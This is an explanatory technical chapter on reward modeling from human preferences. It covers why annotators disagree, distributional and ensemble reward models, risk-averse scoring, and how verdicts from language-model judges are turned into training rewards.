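Maximising average utility has its own dangers. If 1% of users would gain 200 units from propaganda for their cause and everyone else would lose 1, the average is +1.01, so a policy that maximises the average should write the propaganda. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Averaging also requires a common unit of utility, and it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates their preferences.

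Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across people, each of whom ranks all the responses by their own utility. This limits each person's influence, because nobody can place a response above the 100th percentile, however strongly they feel.

Percentiles still carry some information about how strongly people prefer a response, but not in the college-aid example, where there are only two responses. Suppose the chatbot could give many different answers. The well-off 80% of customers place the answer without the grant at the 50th percentile and the one with it at the 45th, while low-income students place them at the 50th and the 100th. The answer with the grant then gets the higher reward, with an average of 56 against 50, even though 80% of customers prefer the other one.

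The Borda count also has merits as a voting rule. If everybody prefers A to B, it always ranks A higher, though *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* notes that it doesn't always follow the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. This can be an advantage. In the earlier example of five people, two ranked the Condorcet winner last, but nobody ranked the Borda winner last.

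Developers who want a different rule can often apply it to the same data. For instance, they could use a pairwise preference model to count how many other responses each response beats by a majority. Some rules, such as choosing the response that the most people rank first, need more than pairwise data.

For the college chatbot, though, asking students whether they might qualify for the grant is better than using any rule that picks one answer for everybody. The Borda count is a reasonable way to settle disagreements that developers can't avoid, but training on pooled data also applies it to disagreements that one more question would resolve.

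### How often people disagree, and why

Pooling would do little harm if all disagreement were random error of the same size for every response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this holds in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). They released the individual judgements behind both, because public datasets usually had one annotator per pair or published only a combined label.

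They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
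| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. In one verbosity example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. In an example of an unclear request, a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust server, while in the other it shows a command prompt and waits for input.

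Most of these causes are differences in what people want. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. They also agreed with each other only moderately when labeling the causes (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was just under 0.6 on both datasets). Errors, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contribute to the disagreement in up to a quarter of the diverging pairs.

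*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) reports how often annotators disagree in the same two datasets. In MultiPref, annotators preferred opposite responses in 46% of pairs, which is higher than the 39% above because this count includes slight preferences. When annotators judged harmlessness alone, they were unanimous on 87% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, 43% of responses have helpfulness ratings that differ by at least 2 points on a 0–4 scale.

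These totals can't show how much disagreement is genuine. If four annotators had the same preferences but each independently made a mistake 14% of the time, they would still disagree on about 45% of pairs. The totals can also miss real disagreement. If people split 80 to 20 on a pair, four annotators will all agree 41% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many more judgements per pair of answers to open-ended questions and found that the votes were often split almost evenly.

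The contrast between qualities is better evidence that the disagreement isn't all error, since careless annotators would be careless about harmlessness too. But some of the unanimity on harmlessness may be easy to reach, because two answers about necklaces are both harmless. Correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 also point towards error. They should depend much less on taste than helpfulness ratings, but they differ by 2 points or more on 42% of responses, almost as many as for helpfulness. Mistakes and different uses of the scale probably explain part of both figures.

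Some of the disagreement may also come from the unstable judgements described earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where the matched prompts were less alike, the figure was 36%. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Age, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't remove it by screening for a particular kind of annotator.

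People disagree because of differences in taste, unclear requests, error and unstable judgement, and how much each contributes is uncertain. The evidence shows that disagreement is not only noise, particularly over length and format, but it doesn't justify treating every split vote as a clash of values.

### Firm rewards on split pairs

Two responses that split readers evenly should get equal rewards. To see whether they do, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on each dataset's majority labels, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They then measured the average probability that each model gave to whichever response it favoured:

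| Held-out pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Annotators diverge | 79.8% | 72.2% |
| Annotators diverge, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 73.1% |
| Annotators agree on a tie | 66.3% | 67.3% |

The models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. In MultiPref, they did so most strongly when annotators had strong preferences for opposite responses, though there were only 74 such pairs. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, the same as in the college-aid example, so a policy trained with a weak penalty would almost always write the favoured response.

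Majority labels are part of the cause, because they record a three-to-one vote as if it were unanimous. Training on every annotator's label separately made the models less confident, but on agreed pairs as well as diverging ones. On MultiPref, average confidence fell to 66.9% for agreed pairs and 66.3% for diverging pairs. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly higher for agreed pairs, at 71.8% against 67.8%.

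A small reward gap is therefore not a useful sign that people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed, using a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 (27 billion parameters) and 0.40 (70 billion parameters).

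These models probably learn features that win on average, such as length or neat formatting, and apply them whether or not the readers of a particular answer would agree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly reports that early experiments that mixed pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the reward model spurious cues such as text format. Recording what each preference was based on helped the developers avoid mixing conflicting pairs.

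## Models that predict a distribution of rewards

Two poems can both average 3 out of 5, one because every reader gives it a 3 and the other because half the readers give it a 5 and half a 1. A distributional reward model should predict a wide spread of scores for the second poem, which developers can treat as a warning that people disagree.

A spread can also be wide because the model has seen too little data. If it has seen only three poems in Scots and can't predict how readers will rate a fourth, training it on more Scots poems would narrow the spread. But if readers split evenly between 1 and 5, even ten thousand more ratings would not narrow it. Statisticians call uncertainty that more data can reduce epistemic, and uncertainty that more data can't reduce aleatoric. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that their models are meant to estimate only aleatoric uncertainty, and Dorka (2024)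 says the same of the model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the same spread as a measure of both the model's confidence and annotators' disagreement.

The training losses don't separate disagreement among readers from the model's inability to tell responses apart. A model that can't distinguish a good Scots poem from a bad one minimizes its loss by predicting the whole range of ratings that such poems get, even if readers agree about each poem. In practice, the predicted spread reflects how much judgements vary among responses that the model can't distinguish.

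### Four forms and their losses

The simplest form is a normal distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. If the rewards of A and B are independent, their difference is also normal, so:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

The loss is −log of this probability, with the chosen response as A and the rejected one as B. This is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for each response, so it can represent one poem dividing readers more than another. Suppose A's reward has a mean of 1 and B's has a mean of 0. If both have a standard deviation of 0.5, A wins 92% of comparisons. If B's standard deviation rises to 2, A wins only 69%.

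A normal distribution has a single peak. It would describe the poem with ratings of 1 and 5 as a wide hump centred on 3, which no reader gave. Siththaranjan and colleagues' second form, the categorical model, can have several peaks because it gives a separate probability to each of n evenly spaced values:

loss = −log(sum over i and j of p(i given chosen) × p(j given rejected) × w(i, j))

Here w is 1 if value i is higher than value j, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability that a reward drawn at random for the chosen response is higher than one drawn at random for the rejected response.

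*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It takes the language model's next-word probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to sum to 1, so it needs no new output layer. Its loss gives no credit for ties, which pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. It ranks responses by the average of the nine ratings, weighted by probability. Using the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

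Dorka's quantile reward model (QRM) learns from ratings. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, so the 0.5 quantile is the median. To learn quantile τ, the model predicts a value q for each response and minimises:

loss = τ × (rating − q) if the rating is at least q, or (1 − τ) × (q − rating) if it is lower

If five ratings are 1 and five are 5, then with τ = 0.25, predicting 3 gives a total quantile loss of 10, while predicting 1 gives a loss of 5. The model therefore learns to predict 1 for the 0.25 quantile and, by the same reasoning, 5 for the 0.75 quantile, whereas with squared error it would learn to predict 3.

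QRM reuses ArmoRM's frozen backbone and 19 objectives. For each objective it fits 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, and a gate like ArmoRM's combines them into one distribution. The gate is trained using the mean of that distribution as the reward. QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench against 90.8 for ArmoRM. Dorka suspects QRM did better because it handles conflicting annotations better, but leaves training on raw, conflicting labels to future work. GPT-4 produced all the ratings for the UltraFeedback objectives, so the spread in those distributions reflects how poorly the frozen features predict GPT-4's ratings, not disagreement between people.

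The newest form comes from *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026). Diffusion models, which are best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into data. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to ratings. During training they mix a response's real ratings with noise:

noisy ratings = √a × real ratings + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and changes from step to step, so the training ratings range from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. The network takes the noisy ratings, the step number and a frozen backbone's representation of the text as input, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction over the objectives that have ratings. To score a response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which gives one sample of the 19 scores. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape. Single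 samples are unreliable. The model got 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with one sample per response and 65.6% with 32.

Wang and colleagues also train a version on comparisons. Because comparisons contain no ratings, they assign a target of 0.5 to each chosen response and −0.5 to each rejected one, and add a Bradley-Terry loss. A response that wins some comparisons and loses others then has targets one point apart, however strongly people feel about it. When scoring, both versions use a setting called guidance, which multiplies the text's influence on the predicted noise by seven, so the samples don't exactly follow the distribution that the network learned.

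### Cycles

Normal distributions can't represent a cycle of preferences. The formula gives response A more than a 50% chance of being preferred to response B whenever A's mean is higher. The standard deviations change only how far the probability is from 50%, so the means put all the responses in a consistent order.

Categorical distributions can represent some cycles. Butler and Pogrebna's three lotteries fit on the scale from 1 to 9, so three poems whose rewards have the same distributions form the same cycle:

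| Comparison | Winning draws | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 4, 9} over {1, 6, 8} | 2 over 1, 4 over 1, 9 over all three | 56% |
| {1, 6, 8} over {3, 5, 7} | 6 over 3 and 5, 8 over all three | 56% |
| {3, 5, 7} over {2, 4, 9} | 3 over 2, 5 over 2 and 4, 7 over 2 and 4 | 56% |

With independent draws, the three preference probabilities in such a cycle can't all exceed about 62%, however many values the distributions have. Independent draws therefore can't reproduce the cycle in the three readers' votes, where each poem got 67% of the votes against the next.

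The cycle also disappears when developers score responses by their average reward, as they normally do. All three poems have an average of 5, so best-of-N sampling would treat them as equal. To make use of the cycle, developers would have to compare the distributions pair by pair and optimise for something like the minimax winner.

### Who agrees with whom

The limit on cycles has a more general cause, which is that a separate distribution for each response doesn't record which people gave which ratings. Suppose half the readers love rhyme and half love jokes. Poem A rhymes. In one case poem B is a slightly worse rhyming poem, and in the other it is a funny poem that doesn't rhyme:

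| Poem B | Rhyme lovers rate A and B | Joke lovers rate A and B | Readers who prefer A | Prediction from separate distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyming | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 | 100% | 75% |
| Funny | 5 and 1 | 2 and 4 | 50% | 75% |

In both cases, half of A's ratings are 5 and half are 2, while half of B's are 4 and half are 1. A model that predicted these distributions perfectly would give A a 75% chance of being preferred both times, and would be wrong both times. It would also be wrong about the three readers with the cycle. Each of their poems got one 1, one 2 and one 3, so all three distributions are identical and the model would predict 50% for every pair.

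QRM has the same problem within a single response. Its gate takes a weighted average of the objectives' quantiles, so it combines low scores on one objective with low scores on the others. Suppose half the readers rate a poem 5 for humour and 1 for rhyme, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every reader's overall score is 3, but QRM would predict that half the readers score the poem 1 and half score it 5.

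Zhang and colleagues, who studied why annotators' preferences diverge, add a correlation ρ to the mean-and-variance model. The difference between two rewards then has the variance:

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2 × ρ × σ(A) × σ(B)

For the two rhyming poems, the means are 3.5 and 2.5 and both standard deviations are 1.5. With ρ = 0, A wins 68% of comparisons, and with ρ = 0.9 it wins 93%, much closer to the true 100%. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They reason that annotators give similar responses similar rewards. But ρ can't be negative when it's computed this way, and the case with the funny poem needs a negative correlation. They also use ρ only in training, since a new pair has no votes to compute it from.

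They also change the loss so that the model learns from how strongly each annotator preferred a response. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted and actual shares of annotators giving each answer. The model can therefore distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree with each other, which the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models can't do. If two responses have equal means and the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts 79% ties. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 20% ties and that 45% of annotators will significantly prefer one response or the other.

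### Ensembles of whole viewpoints

Another solution is to keep several complete reward functions, each of which stands for a consistent point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function a weight and require that, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer A equals the share of people who prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration, and measure the error as:

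error = average over pairs of (weight preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

Two equally weighted reward functions, one for rhyme lovers and one for joke lovers, reproduce both the 100% and the 50% in the table. Three functions reproduce the three readers' cycle exactly. But each function ranks responses consistently, so no ensemble can represent a cycle whose three probabilities add up to more than 2.

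Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions an ensemble needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, and doesn't depend on the size of the population. As in polling, the preferences of k randomly chosen people estimate the population's with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 people are enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. But even with one prompt and exact knowledge of how people split on every pair, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

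They also show that developers can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, but this guarantee is weak when people disagree with each other a lot. A function counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best possible function does. In their version of MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function disagrees with 37% of judgements, and an extreme one must disagree with at least 74%.

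Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time. The first learns to match the share of annotators who preferred each response, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. They then adjust all the weights. Unlike VPL and PAL, the method doesn't need a record of who made each comparison, but it needs several annotators per pair.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could have. The comparison favors the ensembles, because it treats a single function as predicting either 0% or 100% for every pair. If people split 60 to 40, a single function's error is at least 0.16, while a model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.01. Always predicting 50% beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have been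 a fairer comparison, because it also predicts probabilities between 0% and 100%.

The functions in a calibrated ensemble needn't correspond to real groups, either. Suppose half of people rank three poems A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Yet B is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that anonymous comparisons can't distinguish such populations, so they aim for any ensemble that matches the pairwise splits. To find out which response most people like best, developers would have to ask for rankings or for a favourite among several.

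### The scale of the spread

Comparisons also leave the size of the spread undetermined. In the mean-and-variance model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference probability of 76%, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Bradley-Terry avoids this problem because its noise has a fixed size.

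The multiplier can differ between prompts, like the constant that can be added to Bradley-Terry rewards, so the data can't show whether a poem written for one prompt divides readers more than a gift suggestion written for another. Within one prompt, the ratio between two responses' spreads can still be meaningful, but a dataset of isolated pairs offers little evidence about it, because the model has to infer two means and two standard deviations from each pair's single preference probability.

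Comparisons constrain categorical models even less, because they show only which reward is higher. A poem with half its ratings at 4 and half at 6 wins half its comparisons with a poem that everybody rates 5, and so does a poem with half its ratings at 1 and half at 9.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve the problem for normal distributions with two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. Suppose developers know what share of people would rate a response above a lower threshold τ₁, and what share would rate it above a higher threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the cumulative normal curve Φ equals those two shares. Then:

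σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7 out of 10, and 84% of people rate a poem above 4 while 16% rate it above 7. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. If the shares for another poem are 60% and 40%, its mean is also 5.5 but its standard deviation is 5.9. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. In a simulation with known means and spreads, Fang and colleagues recovered both, which a model trained only on comparisons could not do.

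For real data, they add a second loss for predicting whether each response falls in the low, middle or high band. They tested this on datasets with several judgements per pair. The Bradley-Terry model in the table also learned from the share of votes on each pair, and the last column gives the range over three sources of anchor labels:

| Training data and base model | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
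|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 3 billion parameters | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion parameters | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion parameters | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion parameters | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

These are accuracies on RewardBench. With 3 billion parameters, the plain mean-and-variance model does no better than Bradley-Terry overall. It is clearly better only on MultiPref with 8 billion parameters. The version with anchors nearly always beats both.

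The anchors probably don't help by fixing the scale, because the labels didn't come from groups of people. One set came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and the others came from two DeepSeek models that rated each response on six qualities. The anchored model therefore had a good teacher, and Fang and colleagues don't report results for a Bradley-Terry model with the same teacher. The labels also don't meet the condition in the proof, because a single scorer puts a response in one band without estimating what share of people would put it there. The resulting spread may mostly show how hard the scorer is to predict.

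Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs for ties and significant preferences also set the scale, using only people's answers. Models that learn from ratings, such as QRM, take their scale from those ratings.

### Does the spread follow disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues gave their distributional models the same test for divisive pairs on which ordinary reward models had done no better than guessing. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair above a random other pair:

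| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, independent rewards | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with correlation and strength of preference | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Five categories, trained on individual ratings | not tested | 0.65 |

The distributional models are not much better than chance at detecting divisive pairs. Even the best would rank the less divisive of two pairs first about a third of the time. Adding the correlation and the strength of preference also raised accuracy at predicting the preferred response on MultiPref from 53% to 66%, about the same as Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues changed the correlation and the loss together, so it is unclear which helped. The five-category model did best at detection, perhaps because it learned from separate ratings of each response rather than inferring a distribution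 from comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for disagreement across a whole dataset by calculating the share of total variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' means. A lower share suggests more hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 0.77 on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 on the two combined, where the criterion is hidden. The corresponding shares for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data is good evidence that both models' predictions reflect the mixed criteria. The absolute values are less informative because the two models' shares differ so much on the same helpfulness data.

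Wang and colleagues compared their diffusion model's samples with people's ratings in HelpSteer2. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is how many rating points probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution of ratings for every response. The diffusion model also did best on the two other measures of distance.

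For correctness, the Wasserstein distance was again lower than the baseline's, at 0.85 against 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on the other two measures. With so few ratings per response, even a perfect model would have a distance above zero, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

The samples also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, this happened on 38% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, 56% of those with a range of two points or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Separate clusters are still a poor sign of disagreement about any particular response, since they also appear often when people roughly agree.

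### Using the spread to avoid bad responses

A model that predicts a distribution can rank responses by a low quantile, so that a response ranks high only if nearly all of its distribution is high. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. A model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF should predict a wide spread of rewards for the harmful answer, because it is good by one criterion and bad by the other.

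For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. If a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, its 0.01 quantile is −3.7. A safe answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −1.2 and ranks higher. The results were:

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
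| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Models that predicted a distribution did slightly worse when they ranked answers by the mean. The improvement came entirely from ranking by the low quantile. These figures measure which answer the reward model prefers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with it. If developers know which criterion each annotator used, they can do better by training two separate models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but it was useless for judging helpfulness.

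Dorka did train policies, using QRM's distributions and a score that weights low rewards more heavily:

score = average of −e^(−λ × reward)

With λ = 1, a poem that everybody rates 3 scores −0.05, while a poem that half the raters give 1 and half give 5 scores −0.19. The resulting policy had higher rewards at the low quantiles than a policy trained on the mean, and about the same average reward. However, these measurements came from QRM itself, so they show that the training worked as designed but not that people would see fewer bad answers.

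Using the predicted distribution has a small benefit in best-of-N sampling. Wang and colleagues ranked responses by their mean reward minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved accuracy over ranking by the mean alone in all nine settings they report, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Fang and colleagues also found that selecting by lower quantiles gave better responses, as judged by a separate reward model.

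Abstaining from uncertain decisions improves accuracy more. Wang and colleagues use their model's samples to estimate the chance that the runner-up is better than the response the model picked, and discard the 30% of decisions where that chance is highest. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, with the largest gain in mathematics, from 50.8% to 57.0%. For pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%, which implies that the model was right on about 64% of the discarded pairs.

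An ordinary reward model can also abstain, by discarding pairs with a small reward gap. Wang and colleagues don't report how well that works, so it is unclear how much the full distribution adds. A mathematics problem has only one right answer, so a wide spread reflects the model's uncertainty. The improvement on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence about performance on contested preferences.

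### Minority tastes

Penalising spread often penalises minority tastes. Dorka presents this as an advantage, since a response that some users find excellent and others find poor can make a chatbot worse to use. But optimising a low quantile or penalising the standard deviation would also make a policy prefer a poem that everyone finds passable to one that half its readers love.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation penalizes a large benefit to a minority in the same way as a large harm. In the college-aid example, mentioning the Pell Grant has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, while leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everybody. If a model predicted these distributions exactly and ranked responses by the mean, the chatbot would mention the grant. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations lowers the score to −0.56, so the chatbot leaves the grant out, as it would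 under Bradley-Terry.

A low quantile depends only on the bottom of the distribution. The 0.01 quantile is −1 with the grant and 0 without it, so a chatbot that maximizes it also leaves the grant out, because the majority finds the information mildly annoying. Maximizing a low quantile does protect a minority that an answer would seriously harm. If an answer were worth +3 to 80% of students and −10 to the rest, its mean would be 0.4, but its 0.01 quantile would be −10, so the chatbot would avoid it. The chatbot would also avoid propaganda that delights 1% of users and bothers everyone else.

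The penalty on spread may lower the reward for unusual responses even when nobody objects to them. A reward model that has seen few poems in Scots will predict a wide spread for a new one, so a policy trained to avoid spread would learn to write something more familiar. More ratings of such poems would correct this, but a policy that has stopped writing them won't produce any for annotators to judge.

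Whether to penalise spread therefore depends on why people disagree. If some annotators reject an answer because it is dangerous, the penalty is useful, as in the jailbreak test. If they just prefer another style, it would be better to ask the user or offer both versions. None of the four forms can distinguish these cases, because a distribution of rewards doesn't record who gave the low rewards or why. An ensemble of whole viewpoints preserves more of this information. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate policy for each reward function, then showing users several answers or letting them choose a policy.

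## Language models as judges: how verdicts become rewards

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, while a generative judge is a language model that writes out its evaluation. It can list criteria for the prompt, discuss the responses and then end with a score or a verdict. In pointwise judging it reads one response and gives it a score, and in pairwise judging it reads two and names the better one. (Pairwise classifiers also name the better response, but they write no reasoning first.)

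Reasoning lets a judge check an answer before choosing. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One response is a bare list in the right order. The other puts 9.11 first but introduces its answer with a full sentence. A judge that goes by presentation picks the incorrect response, while one that works out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 before choosing picks the correct one.

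### Training a judge

Any capable chat model can act as a judge when prompted, but training improves it. Most preference datasets contain no reasoning for a judge to imitate, so Huang, He and colleagues generated some for Think-J. They started with 10,000 carefully checked comparisons and kept 707 that covered varied requests and that a judge had got wrong at least once in three attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for these, and the new judge learned to imitate it.

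In the second stage, the judge writes several judgements of the same pair. Each one earns 1 point if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. There is a half-point penalty for a badly formatted judgement, and a further term for how well the judge estimates the strength of the preference on a scale from 1 to 3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the judgements with one another:

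advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If three of four judgements match the label, each of the three has an advantage of 0.58 and the fourth has −1.73. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, without anyone grading the reasoning itself. If all four match, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

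Huang, He and colleagues compared the result with a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base on the same data. These are accuracies on RewardBench:

| Base model and data | Prompted judge | After the 707 examples | Bradley-Terry | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 68.8% | 76.5% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 68.8% | 76.5% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 77.4% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
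| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 77.4% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 85.3% |

Think-J's lead over Bradley-Terry ranges from 0.2 to 8 points. These figures slightly overstate the lead because Huang, He and colleagues tried two versions of the second stage and report the better one each time. Reasoning doesn't always help. When they asked the untrained Llama model to reason before choosing, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.8%.

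*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters that scores one or more responses to a prompt. Before scoring, it writes principles that suit the prompt and a critique based on them. Each run can produce different principles, so developers run it several times and combine the scores by voting, using a second model to improve on a plain vote. Repeating an ordinary reward model would add nothing because it gives the same score every time. According to the paper, extra runs of the judge can help more than training a larger one.

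A judge that reasons can still be worse than a Bradley-Terry model at predicting what people choose. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for DeepSeek-GRM and for a Bradley-Terry model that the same team trained on the same number of examples. The judge scored higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench (86.0% vs. 81.7%) but lower on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena (64.7% vs. 68.3%).

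### From verdicts to numbers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, but a pairwise judge only decides which of two responses is better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RRC* why the probability that the judge gives its verdict works badly as a reward. Once a judge has written that poem A has the better rhymes and should win, it gives the answer "A" a probability near 100%, however close the poems are in quality. In their tests, a pairwise judge ranked responses much better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data, but it lost most of that advantage when they used its probabilities as rewards.

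Developers therefore compute rewards from the verdicts themselves. Suppose the policy writes four goldfish poems, and the judge's verdicts consistently put them in the order A, B, C, D. The simplest conversion compares every pair and rewards each poem with its win rate. A cheaper one picks a reference poem, here C, and rewards the poems that beat it. A third runs a knockout tournament, and the rewards depend on how far each poem gets:

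| Poem | Win rate over all pairs | Against reference C | Knockout, first round A–D and B–C | Knockout, first round A–B and C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.33 | reference | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two poems that lose in the first round share third and fourth place, which are worth 0.33 and 0. The reference method can't rank A against B, since both beat C. The knockout always finds the best poem if the verdicts are consistent, but an unlucky draw eliminates B in the first round and gives it the same reward as D.

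In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the role of luck by seeding the tournament. They first compare every response with a reference, the one the policy writes when it always picks the most likely next word. Then they draw the strongest responses against the weakest. This roughly doubles the number of comparisons, so it saves nothing in a group of four, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the group:

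| Method | 4 responses | 8 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 6 | 28 | 4,950 |
| One reference from the group | 3 | 7 | 99 |
| Knockout | 3 | 7 | 99 |
| Seeded knockout | 6 | 14 | 198 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles all these figures.

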